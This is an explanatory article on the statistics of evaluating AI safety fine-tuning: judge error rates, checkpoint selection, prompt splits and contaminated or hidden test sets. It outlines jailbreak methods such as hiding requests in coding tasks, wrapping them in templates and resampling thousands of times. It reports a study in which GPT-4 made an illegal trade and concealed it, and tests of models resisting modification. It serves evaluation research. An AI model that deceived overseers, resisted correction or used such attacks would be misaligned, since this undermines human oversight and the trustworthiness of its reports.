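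By this rule, a developer who wants to claim a harmful response rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 independent prompts with no failures. Drawing 100 responses to each of 30 prompts can also produce 3,000 clean responses, but this is much weaker evidence. It shows that those 30 prompts rarely elicit harmful responses, but as many as 10% of the prompts in the population could still do so.

If every try is independent and has the same chance p of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries. These assumptions are reasonable when someone resends one prompt under fixed settings, because the model samples each response afresh. They fail when an attacker learns from each refusal, or when p is the average rate for a whole set of prompts.

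In the simple population, for example, 90% of prompts never succeed. The other 10% have a 60% chance on each try and almost always succeed within 50 tries, so about 10% of all prompts do. The formula, using the average rate of 6%, gives 95%. Training with an even effect lowers the chance on each vulnerable prompt from 60% to 40%, but about 10% of prompts still succeed within 50 tries. Training with an uneven effect fixes a third of the vulnerable prompts, which reduces that share to 6.7%. Only the uneven effect makes much difference to someone willing to ask 50 times, but a test with one response per prompt can't distinguish the two because both lower the average rate to 4%.

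### Choosing among checkpoints and training runs

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint favours lucky ones, and the size of the effect depends on how the developer tested them. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true harmful-output rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 400 prompts, which gives a standard error of 1.09 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent estimates falls, on average, about 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so the winning checkpoint will score about 3.3% and appear a third safer even though its true rate is still 5%.

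This assumes that the ten errors are independent, as they would be if each checkpoint had its own prompts. Developers normally use one set for all of them. If that set is easy, every checkpoint scores too well by about the same amount, which doesn't affect which one wins. Suppose that, for all ten checkpoints, one prompt in ten draws a harmful response half the time and the rest never do. The checkpoints' scores then differ only by chance in the individual responses, and the winner scores about 3.8% with one response per prompt and about 4.6% with ten. The shared error remains, so an easy set will still make the winner look safer than it is. It is safest to choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

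Training also adds chance variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary question-and-answer data and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. When they ran the test five times on one model, the scores varied enough that chance could have affected a researcher's conclusions, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. They also repeated the training five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests after one training run and 82% after another.

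With 440 prompts, random variation in responses would typically spread five scores over at most about 4.6 points, so differences between the training runs probably account for some of that nine-point gap. It is the widest gap among many combinations of model, data and training length, so most will be smaller. Fraser and colleagues studied how ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety, and the spread after safety fine-tuning may differ. In both cases, testing more prompts can establish that one checkpoint is safer than another, but showing that the training method makes models safer requires several training runs.

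Checking many results at once also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer compares two equally safe versions in 16 independent policy areas, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 56% chance that at least one area will appear to have changed. Analysts can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Chandrahas applied such a correction to published scores for nine models on a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking lost statistical significance as a result. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

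### Testing the test itself

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, combined paired comparisons, clusters and repeated responses in one experiment. He also checked whether the resulting test could detect changes of known strength, which he created by training models on measured amounts of harmful material to make them *less* safe.

The test had three parts. One tested whether the model would turn down access or resources its task did not need, and another tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each had 30 questions, written in six ways. The third part had 35 harmful requests from a public collection. Kaplan used two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B answers directly, while Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing first, and a setting turns this off.

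The first check, a null test, compares a model with itself. Every version of each model answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On the questions about resources, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. Any developer can do the same check by testing the old model twice before comparing it with the new one. However, the check can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on two different models.

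Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The baseline was the version trained only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can change a model. In that version, the refusal rate on the harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than in the original model for Llama, and 31 points lower for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. If the original models had been the baseline, these drops would also have been attributed to the harmful answers. A study of safety fine-tuning could similarly compare the safety-tuned model with one trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

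The smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time was 2.8 standard errors. For the questions about resources, this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned first, because it then gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and its results varied little. In the other conditions it was between 6.5 and 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so they would have been almost useless for detecting a fall from 6% to 4%. Comparing lower rates takes much larger samples. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model.

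The six wordings were not independent. Treating each question as a cluster barely changed the variance of some comparisons but tripled it for others. The labelling software contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons Kaplan broke down, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision far more than better labelling software would. Extra responses to the existing questions should also help, especially when the shift is small and fairly even, because they average out the models' randomness.

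A preliminary run also provided a small example of selection error. Across seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful answers lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. The score on resources fell by about 18 points, and Kaplan chose to study it further partly for that reason. On newly written questions, it fell by 12 points. The first estimate was very uncertain, so the difference between the two drops could be ordinary variation, but some shrinkage is expected when researchers choose a result because it was large.

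The main results for the questions about resources show how much one setting can matter. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of desired answers compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
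| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed largely unaffected by harmful training data until it made up almost all of the training set. When 75% of the data was harmful, Kaplan could conclude with reasonable confidence that any change was smaller than about 3 points, not counting differences of up to about 3 points between the servers used for those runs. But with reasoning off, the same trained model gave the desired answer 30 points less often than its baseline. On medical questions not used in training, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily as the share of harmful data grew.

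Most of the change did not show up when the model reasoned even briefly before answering. In a separate run at the 75% level, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). The model did not appear to be concealing bad intentions, since it followed harmful reasoning with an acceptable answer in under 2% of cases. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's earlier safety training more influence over the answer.

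Kaplan studied two small models and trained them to be harmful, so it remains open whether larger models behave this way, or whether safety fine-tuning can likewise improve answers only with reasoning on or only with it off. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so a developer should run the before-and-after comparison both with and without reasoning, which takes little extra work. Qwen's result with reasoning on was reassuring, and more prompts and responses would only have measured that result more precisely.

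## Whether the judge's labels can be trusted

Testing more prompts and responses makes the measured rate of harmful responses more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the judge's labels. Most large safety tests use an automatic judge. Some judges are classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3, a small language model that Meta fine-tuned to label content safe or unsafe. Others are general-purpose language models prompted with the request, the response and instructions that define harm.

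Developers check a judge by having people label some of the same responses. Kaplan and an AI assistant labelled a sample of 60 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge agreed with them on 96% of those that took a clear position. The same judge did worse on medical advice. It was given correct and harmful answers to 200 questions, and it labelled every correct answer safe but identified only 77% of the harmful ones.

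Overall agreement can hide errors like these. If 6% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless will agree with people 94% of the time. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

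The observed harmful response rate combines the harm the judge catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful both before and after a round of safety fine-tuning. The judge's false-positive rate stays at 2%, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% because harmful responses now open with a warning and sound more cautious.

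| Per 1,000 responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 90 | 50 |
| Harmless responses the judge flags | 18 | 18 |
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 6.8% |

The observed rate falls by 37%, although the model is exactly as harmful as before.

A change in the judge's false-positive rate can be just as misleading. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the observed rate of harmful responses falls from 7.3% to 5.5% when the true rate falls from 6% to 4%. The observed rate would fall by the same amount if the true rate stayed at 6% and the false-positive rate dropped to about 0.1%. Even a small change in the false-positive rate has a large effect because most responses are harmless. Training that only made refusals easier for the judge to recognise, by making them clearer, could therefore lower the observed rate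 without preventing any harm.

### What audits of judges have found

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with people on responses to adversarial prompts. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and put them to four open models, both directly and through four kinds of automated attack. They used one judge, StrongREJECT, to pick out responses that looked harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these on a scale from clear refusal to full compliance. The raters considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

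The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy varied by topic, by request, and by the combination of attack and model. On direct requests, HarmBench's own classifier correctly labeled 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge calls a response harmful would not have helped much. For Llama's responses, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

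These figures come from a subset of responses that are hard to judge. The initial filter removed most of the obvious refusals, and one judge had already wrongly marked every harmless response left in the sample as harmful. On an ordinary safety test, where many responses are plain refusals, the same judges would probably agree with people much more often. The study also provides little evidence about how often judges miss harmful responses, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe.

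The paper's clearest result is that the judge's false alarms can inflate attack success rates. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the correction moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, which creates many chances for a false alarm.

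Correcting for precision removes false alarms from the count but doesn't add back the harmful outputs the judge missed. In the example above, the correction would lower the observed rates from 10.8% and 6.8% to 9% and 5%, so the apparent reduction would grow from 37% to 44% even though nothing had improved.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four small models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The measured harmful response rate was 27% before training and 49% for the version with the best science score. If a later round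 of training restored normal sentences, the measured rate could fall without the model becoming less willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers recommend also reporting perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text and can reveal incoherent output.

Their conclusions also depended on the judge and the prompts. As a small Llama model was trained on general instructions, Llama Guard often labelled fewer of its responses harmful, while a different judge found that it was complying with more requests. Both judges could be right, since a model can engage with a request without providing anything harmful. After a larger Llama model was trained on maths, Llama Guard rated it safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

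Rewording the judge's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful outputs more than a round of training does. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. On the same set of responses from DeepSeek V3, the measured rate of harmful outputs ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, where harm is open to interpretation. For requests about chemical and biological weapons, the rate varied by only 4.3 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was most accurate.

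Even if a developer keeps the wording of the judge's instructions fixed, the choice of wording can determine how two models compare. With one version of Zhang's instructions, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had a harmful response rate of 3.9%. With another, the rates were 5.2% for GPT-4.1 and 17.7% for Kimi K2.5.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) found a similar problem in a before-and-after test of whether extra instructions made medical answers safer. Two judges scored the same 1,200 pairs of responses. Unsafe answers fell by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge's labels, but by only 13.1 according to the other's. The gap between the judges' unsafe rates also varied widely by model. The stricter judge's rate was 54 points higher for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less than 5 points higher for Grok 4.3.

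### When a judge's mistakes cancel

Kaplan argues that a before-and-after comparison largely avoids the problem of an imperfect judge, because the judge's biases cancel if they are the same for both versions. He allows for one exception, a change that lies entirely within the judge's blind spots.

The formula supports a slightly weaker version of this argument. If both error rates stay fixed, then

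observed change = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true change

If the judge's error rates stay fixed, its false alarms mostly cancel when comparing results before and after fine-tuning. The comparison then gets the direction of the change right but understates its size. For example, if the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones, the measured change is 88% of the true change. But safety fine-tuning is meant to change how the model responds to the test prompts, so the error rates may change too.

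*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the condition using AI agents that fix software bugs. Running the repaired software shows whether a fix works, so Li could compare the judges' labels with actual results. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of agent versions. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed enough between versions to have a detectable effect on the result. In eight, the judge's labels indicated an improvement that the software tests could not establish. The judges were also more likely to mistake a failed fix for a working one when it came from a more capable agent.

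Li studied coding rather than safety, and many of Li's pairs used different underlying models, which is a bigger change than one round of fine-tuning. The judge's errors may therefore cancel more often between successive versions of the same model. But Li's results show that using the same judge does not guarantee that they cancel.

Errors that don't cancel can even reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but it came out 11.5 to 12.7 points behind on the judges' labels because the judges were much worse at marking its answers.

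The judge's errors are least likely to cancel out when the judge also guided the training, as MART's reward model did, because the training can then favour harmful responses that the judge misses. Choosing checkpoints by a judge's scores can also favour such responses, though less strongly. Human raters can be misled too. Li cites earlier work in which training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

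The judge may also change between rounds, for instance when its provider releases a new version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains why a developer can't always convert the old scores to the new judge's scale. A simple adjustment works if the new judge is uniformly stricter, but if it weighs the features of a response differently than the old judge did, two responses with the same old score can receive different new ones. The safest approach is to save every response and have the new judge score the responses from both versions of the model.

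### Using a separate judge and human labels

The simplest precaution is to test with a judge that played no part in training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) took this precaution. Plaut trained four open models to act more safely in simulated tasks with tools, such as updating a patient's medication, where a safer model might ask for a missing dose instead of guessing. Two language models judged the example runs, and Plaut built a separate training set from each judge's scores. He then tested each trained model with the judge whose scores were not used to train it.

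The training clearly improved safety as measured by these swapped scores, and 84% of the gain remained after later training for helpfulness. The models had therefore learned something beyond the quirks of a single judge. A developer could also score each model with the judge used in its training, to see how much of the apparent gain is specific to that judge.

Swapping one judge for another can't reveal mistakes that both make. Plaut's two judges used the same instructions and the same list of risks for each task. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three judges all mislabelled a response, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time. Adding more automatic judges is therefore a poor substitute for human labels.

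A useful human audit should mix responses from both versions and hide from the human labellers which version produced each response and how the judge labelled it. The sample must include responses that the judge passed as safe. In the worked example, the judge passes 892 responses before training, 10 of them harmful, and 932 after training, 50 of them harmful. If people label 200 of the passed responses from each version, they should find about 2 harmful responses from before training and about 11 from after.

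If they also label every flagged response, they can estimate the overall rate of harmful responses, which comes to about 10% for both versions. Labelling only some of the passed responses adds a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points to the comparison. With that error, they can still tell that the 4-point drop is false, but they couldn't confirm a real drop of 2 points.

Human labels also need a written standard. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. A developer who counted only responses with usable help would get a lower harmful-response rate from the same data.

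### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends making this correction with error rates estimated from human-labelled responses, and provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate. In the worked example, the correction gives 10% for both versions if the developer measures the judge's error rates separately for each. If the developer reuses the old version's error rates, the new version appears to have a true rate of 5.5%, and the false reduction grows from 37% to 45%.

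Li found the same problem in practice. Correcting the coding comparisons with error rates from the previous version increased their typical error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if those rates differ substantially between models or the judge is poor.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's rate for all responses and adjusts it by the average difference between human and judge labels on a sample from the same model. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a refined version of this method identified the better model, but put its lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. The reduction in human labelling can also be small. In Li's experiment, with 80 human-checkable tasks, adding the judge's labels narrowed the confidence interval by only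 5% compared with the reference results alone.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for showing that one version's harmful response rate is below a fixed limit. The test combines many judge labels with a small human-labelled sample. It converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the observed rate, then lowers this second limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

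Suppose the limit is 5% and the judge again has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. A model exactly at the limit would have an observed rate of 6.4%. With 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 human labels, a model passes if its observed rate is below about 5.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of 4%. With only 100 human labels, the observed rate must be below about 3.9%, which corresponds to a true rate of 2.1%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive rate.

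The judge's labels don't always help. According to Feng and colleagues' formula, compared with using human labels alone, this judge would make a model slightly more likely to pass if its true rate is 4%, but slightly less likely if its true rate is 3%. Their main simulation uses a limit of 25%, far above the rates that many safety tests aim for, and they warn that the method's approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare. They also warn against using the same human labels to choose a judge and to run the final test, since this makes it easier for an unsafe model to pass.

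## Testing on new and reworded prompts

Even with an accurate judge, a lower harmful response rate on the test prompts may not hold for other prompts. Whether it does depends on how the developer chose the test prompts and how closely they resemble the training data.

### Choosing what the test should represent

Evaluators need to define the prompt population precisely enough to sample from it. A usable definition might be "requests that break our policy, from users of our chat app, in English, French or Spanish, in conversations of up to ten messages", whereas "harmful requests" is too vague. Evaluators also need to specify how common each kind of request is, because this can change the result. Suppose a round of safety fine-tuning cuts harmful responses to fraud requests from 10% to 2% and leaves the rate for drug requests at 10%. In a test with equal numbers of each, the overall rate falls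 from 10% to 6%. If four in five real requests are about drugs and the rest are about fraud, the rate in real use falls only to 8.4%.

A developer can draw prompts from each topic separately, so that rare but serious topics get enough of them, and then weight the results by how common each topic is. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, reports in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that its AILuminate safety test has 1,000 prompts per language in each of 12 hazard categories. This gives a useful estimate for every category, but a plain average would treat all 12 as equally common.

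Prompts on one topic should also vary in phrasing, language and conversation length. Combining 12 topics with four styles of phrasing, three languages and three lengths gives 432 combinations, so a test of 1,000 prompts would have only two or three prompts per combination. That is enough to compare languages or styles overall, as long as the developer mixes topics, styles and lengths within each language. If all the Spanish prompts are about drugs, nobody can tell whether the language or the topic caused a high rate of harmful outputs.

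Models are harder to compare on long conversations. In a recorded conversation, the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers and may make no sense after the new model's. A simulated user can respond to each model, but then the two models receive different prompts. A compromise is to keep the conversation identical up to a certain point, including the old model's replies, and compare only the next response. This misses any improvement that would have changed the conversation before that point.

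### Splitting by topic or source

Developers often set aside a random fifth of their prompts for testing. That works if the prompts are independent draws from the population, such as one request from each of 1,000 randomly chosen users, but it works badly if many are variations on the same questions.

Suppose a developer has 200 questions on ten topics, with five wordings of each question, and the model gives harmful responses to 20% of the prompts on every topic. Training on some of the questions then eliminates harmful responses to every wording of those questions, halves them for other questions on the same topics, and has no effect on other topics.

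| How the developer splits the 1,000 prompts | What training and test prompts share | Measured rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Questions and topics | About 0% |
| By question | Topics only | 10% |
| By topic | Neither | 20% |

After a random split, 99.8% of the test prompts have at least one other wording in the training data, so the test mostly measures whether the model recognises a paraphrase. If half of users' new requests are on the topics in training, the true rate is 15%. A developer should report both of the stricter splits, because the random split doesn't show the problem at all and the split by topic doesn't show the partial success. MART's hand-written test set, which covered every topic and attack style in its collection, is closest to the second row.

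The developer can split prompts by source in the same way, training on prompts from some writers, companies or attack programs and testing on prompts from others. The main difficulty is having few groups to hold out. If the test uses two topics out of ten, the result depends heavily on which two, so the developer would ideally repeat the training several times and hold out different topics each time. This may be too expensive for a large model, but smaller training runs can give a rough idea.

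### Finding near-duplicates

Before testing, a developer should search the training data for copies and paraphrases of the test prompts. Exact copies and long runs of shared words are easy to find. To find paraphrases, developers usually measure how similar two prompts are by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning.

In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to score the variety of several sets of attack prompts, with higher scores meaning more variety. Prompts from CodeChameleon, a method that hides requests inside coding tasks, scored 0.29, while AutoRed's own two sets scored 0.80 and 0.83. A thousand prompts from a set like CodeChameleon's may therefore test little more than one way of disguising a request.

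Comparing embeddings can also miss copied requests. GPTFuzzer puts existing requests inside rewritten jailbreak templates, yet its prompts scored 0.91 for how much they differed from the original requests. One of AutoRed's sets scored lower, even though AutoRed does not start from existing requests. The templates probably account for much of GPTFuzzer's score. A developer who compares only whole prompts could therefore overlook a training request inside a new template, and should also compare the requests on their own.

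The developer can use the same similarity scores to measure how far an improvement extends. The developer groups the test prompts by their similarity to the closest training prompt, then compares the old and new versions of the model within each group. If the harmful response rate falls by 80% among the closest prompts and 10% among the most distant, the average reduction depends mainly on how many of each the test contains.

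### Training on one source of prompts

Diao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on prompts from their method, AutoRed, and tested it on prompts from several sources. In AutoRed, an attacker model writes harmful requests from the viewpoint of invented people, such as pharmacists and engineers, instead of rewriting existing requests. A second model predicts how many of six small target models would respond harmfully to each prompt. The Hard set contains the 820 prompts predicted to get harmful responses from all six, and the Medium set contains the 6,342 predicted to get them from five.

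The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on a mix of 7,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 Medium prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of prompts that drew a response judged harmful.

| Test prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed Hard (in-distribution) | 70.4% | 0.4% |
| ReNeLLM (out-of-distribution) | 44.6% | 19.4% |
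| BeaverTails (out-of-distribution) | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| CodeChameleon (out-of-distribution) | 2.6% | 3.7% |

The improvement on the Hard set is almost total, but those prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. The original Llama 3 8B was also one of the six target models, so AutoRed selected prompts that were likely to succeed against it. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them inside tasks such as completing a table, gives better evidence of wider improvement. The rate on that set fell by more than half, so some of what the model learned carried over to another kind of attack. The original model already did well on the other two sets, which left little room to improve.

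A developer could report a 99% reduction using only the first row, or 57% using only the second. Each figure is correct only for the prompts in that row.

The source of the prompts also affects how dangerous a model appears. GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 82% of the Hard prompts but to at most about 3% of the prompts in each of four sets written for earlier research. Diao and colleagues attribute the high rate to requests that look like legitimate professional questions. When they asked DeepSeek's chat model whether the Hard prompts could lead to unsafe answers, it classified only 8% of them as harmful. Some Hard prompts may be harmless questions whose answers the automatic judge flagged, and training a model to refuse those would make it less useful without making it safer.

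### One prompt in 200 wordings

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* shows how much the result can depend on wording. Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, started with a scenario about illegal insider trading that other researchers published in November 2023. In the original experiment, GPT-4 often traded on the inside information and then hid this when questioned.

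Aithos wrote 200 new versions of the prompt: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran each one 100 times on every model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade. Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs on the published wording and at similar rates on versions of about the same length. It almost never did so on the much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 made the trade in over 85% of runs on the published wording and about 1% on the much shorter versions. Aithos describes Llama's rate on the much longer versions inconsistently, as close to zero in one passage and as high and variable in another.

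With 100 runs, the margin of error for Qwen's 31% is about nine points either way, so random variation in the responses can't explain these gaps. But all 200 versions describe the same scenario, so the experiment measures precisely how wording affects responses to that scenario and gives little evidence of how often models help with financial crime in general.

Aithos suspects that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were trained on the published prompt and developed a narrow weakness around it. This is possible, since both models' training data extends beyond November 2023. But the experiment compares finished models without varying their training data, so it can't establish the cause. In a shorter post, *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Aithos says the cause is still an open question and adds that the original researchers had marked their dataset with a canary string, a unique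 piece of text that helps developers filter a document out of training data.

There are at least three other explanations. One is that the published prompt is good at causing this failure. Researchers usually publish a scenario because it worked, so changing it tends to make it work less well. Claude 3 Haiku also failed more on the published prompt and versions of similar length, although Aithos believes the model could not have seen the prompt in training. Aithos accepts this explanation for older models, and it could apply to the newer ones too.

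The much shorter versions may also describe the same crime but leave out some of the pressure that gives a model reason to commit it. Qwen 3 failed at a similar rate on versions about as long as the published text, which suggests that it responds to the amount or structure of detail rather than the exact wording. A model that had memorised the published text should fail more often on it than on those versions.

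A better test of whether seeing the published prompt in training caused the failures would compare two copies of one model, trained on the same data except that only one copy saw the prompt. An easier check would test Llama 3.3 on unpublished scenarios with the same length and pressures. If it fails on those just as often, exposure to the published scenario is an unlikely cause.

Whatever the cause, a developer would have found almost no problem in Llama 3.3 by testing only short versions, but a severe one by testing only the published prompt. Developers comparing two versions of a model should therefore choose wordings that vary in length and detail before seeing any results, and report the spread across wordings as well as the average.

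Researchers found similar weaknesses in earlier chat models, some of which refused a harmful request in English but answered it in a language that was rare in their training data, or when it was in the past tense. The specific tricks may no longer work, but these results are why test sets include such changes.

Translating prompts does not always expose a weakness. In Microsoft's four-language test of Phi-3.5-MoE, the model refused slightly more often in English, but the amount of harmful content did not differ significantly across languages. Microsoft did little testing in languages with less training data and warns that safety training in English may transfer less well to them.

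### Hidden and rotating test sets

Once a prompt is public, it can accidentally end up in training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an example from programming contests in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none out of ten recent ones. Keeping prompts private helps, but testing a commercial model usually means sending every prompt to its developer, who could record them.

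Keeping the prompts secret also makes it hard for outsiders to spot a bad test, and the organisation running the test may sell services to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works, while keeping the prompts private.

For each language, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and a separate 12,000 hidden ones for official tests. MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a model should score about the same on both. A much better score on the practice prompts would suggest that the developer had trained the model on them, which MLCommons asks developers not to do. After an official test, developers receive grades but no list of the prompts their model failed. This limits how much one test can guide the next round of training, although developers can still use a poor grade for one hazard to decide where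 to add data.

Both sets come from the same pool, so a good official result supports a claim about new prompts from that source but not about other kinds of prompts. The test also uses single messages written for it, not conversations or real requests.

The grades are too coarse to track most rounds of fine-tuning. A model receives a "Good" grade if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful responses as a reference system. It could therefore cut its harmful responses by more than half, from 1.4 times the reference rate to 0.6 times, without changing grade. The highest grade requires a harmful response rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 harmful responses to 12,000 prompts.

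AILuminate has grown slowly. MLCommons added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In mid-2026, MLCommons' main page still listed the safety test as version 1.0, alongside a draft jailbreak test, version 0.5. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists Chinese as a language, and reports 59,624 test prompts and 109 models tested. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the ordinary test, but every model tested became less safe when the prompts included jailbreaks.

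Some newer trackers also keep their prompts private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does so to keep them out of training data. In November 2026, it estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Like the system cards, the tracker compares finished models, not rounds of training.

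Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own. Developers can train on public tests, so a rise in the index is weaker evidence of general improvement than a rise on hidden prompts would be. Artificial Analysis also tests open models without external safety filters, but tests commercial models through their developers' own services. A commercial model's score could therefore improve because its developer added a filter, even if the model itself stayed the same.

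A developer can replace some of its own hidden prompts each round. Running the previous model on both the old prompts and their replacements helps show whether the two sets are equally difficult, provided the old prompts have not guided training in the meantime.

### Estimating what the test has missed

No test covers every kind of failure, but the failures testers have already found give some idea of how many they are still missing. Suppose testers find 200 failures and sort them into 40 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. If they set aside each failure in turn and look for another of its kind among the remaining 199, they find no match for 12 of the 200. The Good–Turing method therefore estimates a 6% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

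The 6% is a share of harmful responses, so if 4% of all responses are harmful, about 0.24% of all responses would be harmful in a way the testers had not yet seen. The method does not estimate how many unseen kinds of harmful response exist or how serious they are. The 6% could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones.

The estimate also applies only if the testers keep searching the same way. A team that writes only single messages in English might find almost no new kinds of failure after a few weeks, then find many on its first day of testing conversations in Arabic. Testers who find a trick that works also tend to repeat it, which adds failures of a familiar kind and makes the search look more complete than it is. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort failures into kinds. If they treated every wording as its own kind, all 200 failures would be unique and the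 estimate would be 100%. They should fix the categories before counting and use the same ones for each version of the model.

Coverage may grow more slowly than the number of public tests. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published between 2018 and March 2024, only 12 of which had been used in evaluations of leading models. The benchmarks in use also overlap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

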